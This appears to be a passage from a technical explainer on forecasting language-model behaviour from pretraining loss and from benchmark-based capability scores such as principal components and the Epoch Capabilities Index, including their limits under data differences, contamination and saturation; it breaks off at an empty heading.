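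Their main experiment used three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the smaller two on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks, six in English and six matching ones in Chinese, and plotted each score against the checkpoint's training loss.

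The table gives two correlations between score and loss for each task, pooled over the three sizes. Spearman's measures how consistently the score rises as loss falls, and Pearson's measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For both, −1 indicates a perfect negative correlation.

| Kind of task | English set | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese set | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
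| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Picking a plausible continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Examinations | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
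| Mathematics word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

Almost any measure that improves steadily during training would give a high Spearman correlation, so those correlations alone prove little. It matters more that the points from all three sizes fall on one curve. Du and colleagues report that nobody could tell which model a point came from without the colours on the plot. On the first eight tasks, the pooled Pearson correlations are −0.96 or stronger, so any gaps between the sizes must be small. On the four harder tasks, the correlations are weaker, and the claim of a single curve depends more on looking at the plots.

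Plotting the same checkpoints against compute gave separate curves for different sizes on most tasks. This is expected, because models of different sizes reach the same compute at different stages of training. By the 6ND formula, the 1.5B model used about 2.7×10^22 FLOP in its whole run, while the 32B model used that much in roughly its first 140 billion tokens, less than 6% of its run.

A mid-run checkpoint differs slightly from a finished model because training normally ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate. The team therefore trained 28 smaller models to completion, each with its own learning-rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Again, models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size and token count. But all 28 were at or near chance on the four hard tasks, so this experiment supports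 the claim only for the other eight tasks.

#### The threshold at 2.2

On the eight easier tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, all three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four tasks differ in language, subject and answer format, so their shared threshold is surprising. Du and colleagues suggest the tasks are simply harder. RACE uses much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but each question comes with an article that contains the answer.

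They propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Researchers had usually defined emergence by model size, and the loss definition explains why the size at which an ability appears varies so much. If an ability appears below a loss of η, the loss formula implies that a model has it only when

a/N^α < η − e − b/D^β

so the necessary size depends on the number of tokens. With Besiroglu's constants and η = 2.2, a model would need about 1.4 billion parameters if it trained on 2 trillion tokens, but 3.6 billion if it trained on 200 billion. (This is only an illustration, because the constants and the threshold come from different data.)

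Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps like these come from how researchers score the tasks. Accuracy doesn't rise when a model gets closer to the right answer without reaching it, so steady progress can look like a jump. Du's team therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

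The probability of the correct option began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that the early gains don't reflect any knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with full confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 indicate knowledge, and the models got there only after crossing the threshold.

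This is good evidence that, on these two tests, the flat stretch is not just an effect of scoring. The team did not run the same check on GSM8K. It is also hard to tell a true threshold from the lower end of an S-shaped curve, which levels out at the guessing rate.

The loss of 2.2 does not apply to other model families, and cannot be compared with the 2.065 computed above, because it is measured per token on a bilingual mixture with a 65,000-entry tokenizer. In any family, though, if all the models in the fit are still performing at chance, the fitted line is flat and cannot be used to predict where the rise will begin.

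#### LLaMA and Pythia

Du and colleagues also checked two model series that other people trained. For Meta's first LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores on six tasks off the plots in the original paper. Most points fell on one trend. The exception was the 65B model in the first 10% of its training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect Meta smoothed the curves, which would distort early points most, but they could not confirm this.

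For Pythia, a series of open models with public checkpoints, they measured the loss themselves on the Pile, a large public text collection. Models of all sizes fell on one curve on each of six tasks. Neither series could be used to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints.

Both checks compare models within a single family. Du et al. did not plot LLaMA, Pythia and their own models together, and they warn that losses from different training data are not directly comparable. The study therefore shows that loss accounts for the effects of size and token count within a family, but leaves open whether it also accounts for the differences between families.

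### Pretraining data moves the line

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see which changes alter the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on benchmarks. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and others from models they trained themselves, mostly with around 400 million parameters. Benchmark loss is the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question.

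For each recipe they fitted a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here E_text and E_test are the loss floors, the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The law is "shifted" because it measures both losses from their floors. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If κ is above 1, benchmark loss falls more and more slowly as text loss approaches its floor. The team first estimated the floors from separate fits of loss against compute, then fitted K and κ to between 200 and 800 checkpoints per recipe.

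The law fitted well nearly everywhere, except for some models early in training. The interventions had very different effects:

| What changed | Effect on the fitted relation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data (FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of the Pile) | Large shift |
| Tokenizer, with loss in bits per byte | Minor, with one exception |
| Architecture (Llama, GPT, Mamba) | Very slight |
| Model size | Negligible |
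| Context length (1,024 to 3,076 tokens) | Negligible |
| Learning rate, its schedule, and weight decay | Negligible |

The architecture result is striking because Mamba is not a transformer and processes text quite differently. By contrast, even removing duplicates from the Pile moved the line a little. The exception under tokenizers was a set of public models that did not lie on the line of the team's own models. The public models use one table of weights for both reading and predicting tokens, which might explain the gap, but the team did not test this.

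Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compare individual Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. In the table, text loss is the average over five collections of ordinary text, and benchmark loss is the average over five benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Text loss | Benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
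| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same text loss, 3.58, but their benchmark losses are 0.74 apart. Switching architecture changes benchmark loss by at most 0.16. The two Pile models have the lowest text loss but much worse benchmark loss than the FineWeb-Edu models, so ranking these six models by text loss would wrongly predict which will do best on benchmarks.

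These models are small, and benchmark loss isn't the same as behaviour. Mamba never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, even though the power law fit its loss there well. An analyst who wants a success rate still has to derive it from benchmark loss.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity–capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They tested it on two transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently. With the data fixed, accuracy on several easy benchmarks followed the same trend for both designs. They state that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

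A fit against pretraining loss depends on the pretraining data, which is a problem for forecasting because data is one of the things most likely to differ between developers, and many of them don't disclose it. The fit should transfer well between model sizes and reasonably well between architectures if the data stays the same. Between developers, the analyst should expect offsets, with one developer's models consistently above or below the common line. For example, if a developer filters its data for educational text, its models will probably lie above the line on exam questions, and the analyst can't predict this from the loss.

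### Loss across developers

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. Across 31 public models from many organisations, it found that average scores over 12 benchmarks were almost a linear function of bits per character, measured on text from outside the models' training data. It also fitted knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics separately.

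The two results may be compatible. Averaging 12 benchmarks evens out the strengths and weaknesses that a particular data mixture gives a model. If the 31 models also range from weak to strong, offsets of a few points between model families would hardly weaken the correlation, but would matter a great deal to someone forecasting one behaviour in one new model. Mayilvahanan's team instead trained each model on a single source and chose sources that differed sharply.

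*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later tested a range of open code models on a large set of previously unseen code from GitHub and found that ability was a logarithmic function of bits per character, not a linear one. The difference is easy to miss inside the range of the fit but grows quickly outside it. If models at 0.6 and 0.4 bits per character score 30 and 50, a straight line predicts 60 at 0.3 and 70 at 0.2, while a logarithmic curve through the same two points predicts 64 and 84.

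#### How often the trend is clean

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often individual tasks follow such a trend at all. They trained no new models. Instead, they re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several bodies of text. In the best case the score follows

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

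where L is the loss on a validation text, so the score is a straight line once the analyst has transformed the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if it fitted this kind of line closely. They found 18 such tasks, or 39%.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In the first, scores fell as loss improved. In the second, scores rose and then fell, or the reverse. The third had a trend obscured by noise, and the fourth had no visible trend. In the fifth, which they call breakthrough scaling, an S-shaped curve described the scores better than a line.

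The figure of 39% depends on these definitions. The three authors seem to have sorted the plots by eye, since they give no numerical cut-off for a close fit. Fitting logits already assumes an S-shaped curve, so breakthrough tasks are not necessarily failures for the method described here, though their rise is hard to forecast from models that have not reached it. Tasks without a trend may also be too hard for the models in the study, as MMLU was for Du's 28 small models. Tasks on which scores fell as loss improved are harder to reconcile with the method. The 39% figure is not the chance that any given fit will work, but it does mean that an analyst cannot assume a clean trend without plotting the data.

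The choice of validation text also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4 text, the two groups' HellaSwag scores fell on one curve, which looks like perfect transfer. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss.

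The likely reason is that C4 models are bad at predicting code, which raises their measured loss without making them any worse at HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models were ahead when the validation text was C4 but behind when it was code. A family offset measured on one text can therefore shrink, grow or change sign on another.

Small details of the test can have a similar effect. The same three authors compared results from Gadre's team and a second group, Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tasks that both had used. They put both sets of models on one axis by measuring loss on C4. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two groups had used different prompts and different numbers of worked examples and answer options.

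BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because one of the testing tools had the wrong answers marked as correct.

An analyst can measure loss on at least two kinds of text to see whether the forecast changes, use text close in subject to the behaviour, run every model through the same test code, and look at the plot before trusting the fitted line. None of these steps removes the offsets that come from the training data.

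### After post-training

A chat model has the same pretraining loss as the pretrained model it came from, however much post-training has changed it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised the scores of SmolLM3, an open model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on an instruction-following test.

Measuring the chat version's own loss on the held-out text instead would mix up how much the model knows with how far post-training has moved it away from continuing ordinary text.

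Pretraining loss can still be useful if every model in the fit went through the same post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), where they could feasibly train many models and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The reinforcement learning runs covered four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

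Within the range they tested, the success rate R rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, C_RL. They summarise the results as

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute, which they set at 10^20 FLOP. At that amount the second term is zero and pretraining loss alone predicts success, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 in absolute value. At 10^16 FLOP the correlation was 0.93. So loss predicted performance better after a lot of reinforcement learning than after a little.

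Pretraining loss alone does not determine the second term. The gain per tenfold increase in C_RL, g, was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens, and slightly larger for bigger models. Two models with the same loss but different token counts would therefore perform alike at the reference compute but differently above or below it. A fit for models trained with reinforcement learning needs at least the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning, and probably the token count too.

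Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and found the same pattern. These checkpoints share one model size, pretraining dataset and training recipe, while real model families vary in all three. The relation between g and token count also did not hold on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had little room to improve.

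#### Models with worse loss that learn better

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found cases where the model with the worse loss did better after fine-tuning. They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. They kept everything else the same within each group of models, including the data. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, one of which tests whether a model gives harmful answers.

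For a 1-billion-parameter model with 140 training tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609. Raising it to 0.3 gave 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 gave 2.706. Despite their higher pretraining loss, the two models with higher weight decay did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. By the loss formula with Besiroglu's constants, the increase from 2.609 to 2.706 is about what would result from training a 1B model on 3.4 times fewer tokens.

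Models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning. But Han and colleagues had at most ten models in each group and call their correlations suggestive. Their finding doesn't directly contradict Mayilvahanan's result that weight decay has a negligible effect, because Mayilvahanan's team tested only two values, neither above the usual 0.1, and measured the models before any fine-tuning. Pretraining loss seems to reflect what a model can predict now but miss some of what determines how well it will learn later.

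*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows theoretically that next-token prediction loss does not determine how well a model does after reinforcement learning or with best-of-N sampling, where the model produces N answers and a checker picks the best one. Success in both cases depends on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the model gives to good answers, and models with the same average loss can differ in coverage.

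Suppose model A gives the correct answer to every question with probability 1%. Model B gives it with probability 50% on half of the questions and 0.02% on the other half. Both have the same average loss on the correct answers, because the geometric mean of 50% and 0.02% is 1%. With a single attempt per question, A answers 1% of questions correctly and B answers 25%. With 100 attempts per question, A finds a correct answer to 63% of them and B to only 51%. So when two models have equal loss, which one does better can depend on the number of attempts.

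All 12 of Du's tasks measure abilities. The difficulty is greater for dispositions, because two developers could start from the same pretrained model and produce assistants that differ widely in how readily they refuse a request or flatter a user.

#### Closed models

Measuring bits per byte requires the model's probability for every token of a supplied text. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with open weights. Developers of closed models usually offer only the post-trained version and return the text it generates, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. They rarely publish a pretraining loss, and any they did publish would be based on their private data and tokenizer.

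Outsiders therefore can't place the leading closed models on this axis, which rules out loss for most forecasts about the strongest systems. A developer can use it for its own models, and also knows whether the pretraining data changed between them. Everyone else can fit the trend only on open models and has to guess whether its slope also holds for closed ones.

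## Building a capability score from benchmarks and fitting against it

A capability score requires only a model's answers to benchmark questions, so outsiders can place a closed model on this axis even if its developer has published no parameter count, training compute or loss. Evaluators also test the finished model, so the score, unlike pretraining loss, reflects post-training.

Analysts mostly build the score in one of two ways. Ruan and colleagues apply principal component analysis to a nearly complete table of benchmark results. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which works even when most of the table is empty.

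### Principal components

Principal component analysis replaces many correlated columns of numbers with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. To use it for a behavioural trend, the analyst does the following:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and subtract each column's average from its entries.
2. Find the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of results vary most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always win.) This weighted sum is the first component.
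3. Find the next set of weights in the same way, at right angles to the earlier ones, and repeat.
4. Keep the first few components. A model's values on them form its capability vector, S.
5. Measure the behaviour in each model and fit logit(rate) = α + β·S, where β holds one coefficient per component.

Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both of which have an average score of 50:

| Model | Knowledge exam | Mathematics test | First component | Second component |
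|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −35.4 | −7.1 |
| B | 30 | 20 | −35.4 | 7.1 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 35.4 | −7.1 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 35.4 | 7.1 |

The first component is the sum of the two centred scores divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2. The first accounts for 96% of the variance, but A and B have the same value on it even though A is better at mathematics. A forecast of mathematics scores from the first component alone would give both models 25, which is 5 points too low for A and 5 too high for B.

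Ruan's team assumes that capability connects compute to behaviour in two steps:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

logit(E_m) ≈ β·S_m + α

Here m is a model, f its family and E its error rate on the behaviour. Fitting the success rate instead, as they did in practice, only flips the signs. Only the first line has the subscript f, so families may differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, but any two models with the same S should behave alike.

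To check the first step, the team collected results for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages). Three components captured about 97% of the variance. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

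Within each model family with documented training, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most open families have only three to five sizes, and almost any steady rise through so few points gives a high R². The 97% also depends on the sample. A few components were likely to explain most of the variation, because the models range from barely above chance to strong and several of the benchmarks test similar kinds of common sense.

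Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant component in Ruan's method is largely a proxy for model size, and that the later components fit quirks of the particular benchmarks because principal component analysis has no term for measurement error. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities plus random error produce the scores. When fitted to public leaderboard results, it predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fit more accurately than Ruan's method did.

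A component that tracks model size can still be useful for forecasting, since abilities do grow with size. It would be a problem if the component carried no other information, because the gaps between model families would then return. That seems unlikely, since Ruan and colleagues predicted stronger models from weaker ones better with their components than with compute. Overfitting is a bigger worry and a reason to keep few components when there are few models.

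Measuring a new behaviour on dozens of models is expensive, so Ruan's team also searched for the set of whole model families that minimises the expected prediction error across all the models. With 12 of their 47 smaller models, they got nearly the same curves as with all 47. When they also allowed larger models, the recommended 12 were three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, three of DeepSeek-Coder and four of Falcon. These are all old now, so someone forecasting current models would have to repeat the selection.

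### Capability in units of Llama 2 compute

A component value has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They ask how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model on the behaviour in question. The fitted line gives each model a single number, P = β·S + α. Within Llama 2, P is roughly linear in log compute, P = w log C + b, so the equivalent compute C_eq comes from solving for C:

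log C_eq = (P − b)/w

Suppose the fit gives Llama 2 7B, trained with 8.4×10^22 FLOP, a success logit of −1.0, and Llama 2 70B, trained with 8.4×10^23 FLOP, a logit of 0.5. Then w is 1.5 per order of magnitude of compute. If a model from another family has a logit of 0.2, that is 1.2 above the logit of Llama 2 7B, which corresponds to 0.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 5.3×10^23 FLOP.

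This unit is easy to misread. Its value depends on the behaviour, because β does, so the same model can be rated at 10^23 FLOP on a coding task and 10^24 on a knowledge task. For any model stronger than Llama 2 70B, the value is also an extrapolation. In the example, a model with a logit of 2.0 would be rated at 8.4×10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute of the largest Llama 2, based on a line through three model sizes. The unit also doesn't measure how much compute the model actually used. The Phi models look unusually efficient on a plot of the first component against compute, probably because their compute figures omit the compute used to generate their synthetic training data.

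### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan's team had results for over 99% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Public results on leading models are much patchier, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and people rarely run old models on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind dealt with this. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

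Their approach comes from item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s:

logit(expected score) = s × (A − d)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current description of the index, compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

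#### Models that share no benchmark

Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that was tested on both of their benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Z both have a slope of 0.1. Model K scores 80% on X and 30% on Z, which are logits of 1.386 and −0.847. Dividing the difference between the logits by the slope shows that Z is 22.3 points harder than X. Model L scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model M scores 60% on Z, which puts it 4.1 points above Z's difficulty. M is therefore 26.4 points more capable than L.

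The real fit uses many such bridges and estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. An error in a bridging model's score also distorts the estimated gap between the models it connects. If K had seen some of X's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 70%, the true gap between L and M would be 21.0 points, so one contaminated result on a third model would have added 5.4 points. With dozens of bridging models, the effect of any one is much smaller, but the error can still be large if many of them are contaminated on the same benchmark.

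#### Fitting and scaling the index

The original version fitted the parameters by least squares, with a penalty of strength 0.1 on their squares. Without a penalty, a model that got 100% on everything would have infinite capability. The equation also leaves the scale undetermined, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

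Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. It treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) centred on the expected score, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. Priors, which are assumptions about the parameters set before using the data, replace the penalty. The priors on capability and difficulty are so wide that they have little effect. The slopes share a common distribution, so a benchmark with few results gets a fairly typical slope.

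After the fit, Epoch rescales everything so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (A − A_Sonnet)/(A_GPT-5 − A_Sonnet)

A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to receive a published score. That score is the mean of the model's range, reported with a 90% interval. The two anchors have no interval, so the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to the anchors. The intervals matter for behavioural trends because ordinary regression treats the predictor as exact, and errors in the predictor make the fitted slope too flat.

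The index correctly ranks at least one pair of models that training compute misranks. In Ho's original units, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65, although GPT-5 probably used less training compute.

#### Fitting a behaviour against the index

The analyst fits logit(p) = α + β × ECI, which has the same form as the index's own equation, so the behaviour can be treated as one more benchmark with slope β and difficulty −α/β. With a slope of 0.08, a ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 2.2. Epoch's priors allow only positive slopes, so the fitted score on every benchmark in the index must rise with capability. A behaviour may become less common as capability rises, which is a reason to fit it separately and let β be negative.

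Epoch AI treats its capability scale as linear, so moving from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as moving from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions set the intervals, as they do for IQ. Epoch built the scale so that results on its benchmarks would follow a straight line in logits, but a behaviour unlike those benchmarks may not follow one.

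Epoch AI reports that the index's rank correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High values are expected because these benchmarks are inputs to the index. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which avoids this problem, is 0.73. Both figures also depend on which models are in the sample. Benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly than ones covering a few recent months, because any two tests will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2. Rank correlation also measures only how well the order of models matches, but a forecaster needs to know how far the predicted rate will be from the real one.

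### Adding family terms

A new model often belongs to a family whose smaller members already have test results, and neither construction makes direct use of them. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, add them with a term for each family. A model has several skills, and each skill is

skill = u_f + b₁ ln N + b₂ ln D + b₃ (ln N)(ln D)

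with N in billions and D in trillions. The family term u_f is the same for every size in the family and is a family offset in the skill itself. The coefficients b are the same for all families. The expected score on a benchmark is then

g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η)), with η = λ·(skills) + c

where g is the score from pure guessing, λ says how much the benchmark draws on each skill, and c sets how easy it is.

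The data were 285 models in 170 families, with scores on up to 12 benchmarks. The fit improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so the team used four and tied each to a benchmark that measures only that skill. The coefficients differ a lot between skills:

| Skill and the benchmark that defines it | ln N | ln D | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
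| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Logic and language puzzles (BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

By these numbers, doubling the parameters and halving the tokens keeps compute the same but lowers mathematical skill by about 0.24 and raises common sense by about 0.32 (ignoring the small interaction). Compute alone therefore can't predict either change.

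I would read the token coefficients cautiously, partly because families have fewer than two models on average. Sizes within a family often share a token count, as in Llama 2, so nearly all the evidence on tokens comes from comparing different families. The method assumes that a family's quality is unrelated to its N and D, but newer families tend to have both more tokens and better data. The fit may therefore attribute some of the effect of better data to tokens.

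The family terms are large. The method scales each skill so that these terms have a standard deviation of 1. For a model of about a billion parameters, a family term one standard deviation higher in mathematics has the same effect as training on 3.6 times as many tokens. If nobody has tested any model from a family, the analyst has to allow for that whole spread. One or two results from a smaller model in the family narrow it. These results can come from tests of other behaviours that use the same skill, because the family term applies to the skill.

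Cai's team checked this on models such as Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B, which they left out of the fit while keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score, though the intervals for two hard reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide.

Cai and colleagues' method has two limits for forecasting. It treats a chat model as a separate family from its pretrained version, because post-training has unpredictable effects, so results from the pretrained model are less help in predicting the chat model. It also gives each family its own intercept but assumes the same slope for all of them. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.46 of their units per tenfold increase in compute in Llama 2 but by only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, though they doubt the Llama 3.1 figure. If it is right, a shared slope would overestimate the capability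 of the larger Llama 3.1 models.

Adding family terms also means we need to know N and D again, so this version of the score doesn't help with closed models.

### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same score can have different strengths, as A and B did in the invented example. Ho's team found such differences in its residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse.

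Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the pattern behind these residuals by running a principal component analysis on the data underlying the index. The first component, a general one with positive weights on every major benchmark, captured about half the variance. Ruan's captured 80%, but a lower share is unsurprising for a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The second component was high for models that are good at agentic tasks (acting over many steps, for example by operating a computer) but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

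The second component was borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce, and Epoch had to fill in missing scores before computing it. Still, it fits what is publicly known about Anthropic's priorities. If the behaviour is agentic, a forecast from the general score alone will probably be too low for Claude models.

Epoch discusses two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. A single underlying ability may make models better at everything, or abilities may be separate and developers may improve them all at once under pressure from customers. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though Epoch takes its second component as weak evidence for separate abilities. The distinction matters for behavioural trends because, if developers are raising each ability separately, a behaviour that no developer is working on may not follow the index.

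Scores with more dimensions are harder to estimate reliably. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fits four skills, which it calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It tests every reasoning setting separately and includes groups of humans alongside the models. Only 6% of the resulting table was filled, about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs gave different sets of axes until the Lab added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases in a model line tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently on the agentic axis.

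The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version. Part of that gain probably comes from including humans in the data, since they find some tests easy that models find hard, so an analyst comparing only models may see a smaller gain.

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to the different models they tested and to benchmark sets that were too narrow. There may be no correct number. For forecasting, it makes sense to start with the general score, check whether the residuals cluster by developer, and add a second predictor only if they do. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are an easier alternative when the behaviour falls clearly within one of those areas.

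### Benchmark choice, contamination and saturation

The score depends on which benchmarks are in it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions. Epoch AI also refits the index whenever it adds data, so a model's score can shift without the model being retested. An analyst should record which version supplied the scores and use only one version in each fit.

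Contamination raises the scores of models that saw test questions in training, and optimising for specific benchmarks raises scores even without a leak. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. On a new behaviour that nobody has optimised for, such models would fall below the common line, which for practical purposes is a family offset. Cherry-picking by developers adds a similar bias, which Epoch tries to reduce by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Ruan's team acknowledges that its method does not account for contamination.

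Saturation is a different problem. A benchmark distinguishes between models only near its own difficulty, and its slope and noise determine how wide that useful range is, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. On ARC-AGI's slope, the difference between 49% and 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and between 97% and 99% to 5.3. Near the top of the scale, a few faulty answer keys could therefore look like a large gap in ability. Epoch's noise formula protects against this by giving extreme scores less influence. By my calculation, a score of 98% carries about a thirteenth as much information about capability as a score of 50%. Old benchmarks therefore have almost no influence on the scores of the strongest models, which depend on whichever few hard tests they have taken.

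The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the models scored close to zero on them. Ruan's first component partly avoids this problem by combining tests that saturate early, such as HellaSwag, with ones on which small models are still guessing, such as GSM8K. The component gives a smooth scale over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, but a score above the level of every benchmark in the set would still mean very little.

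### The test harness

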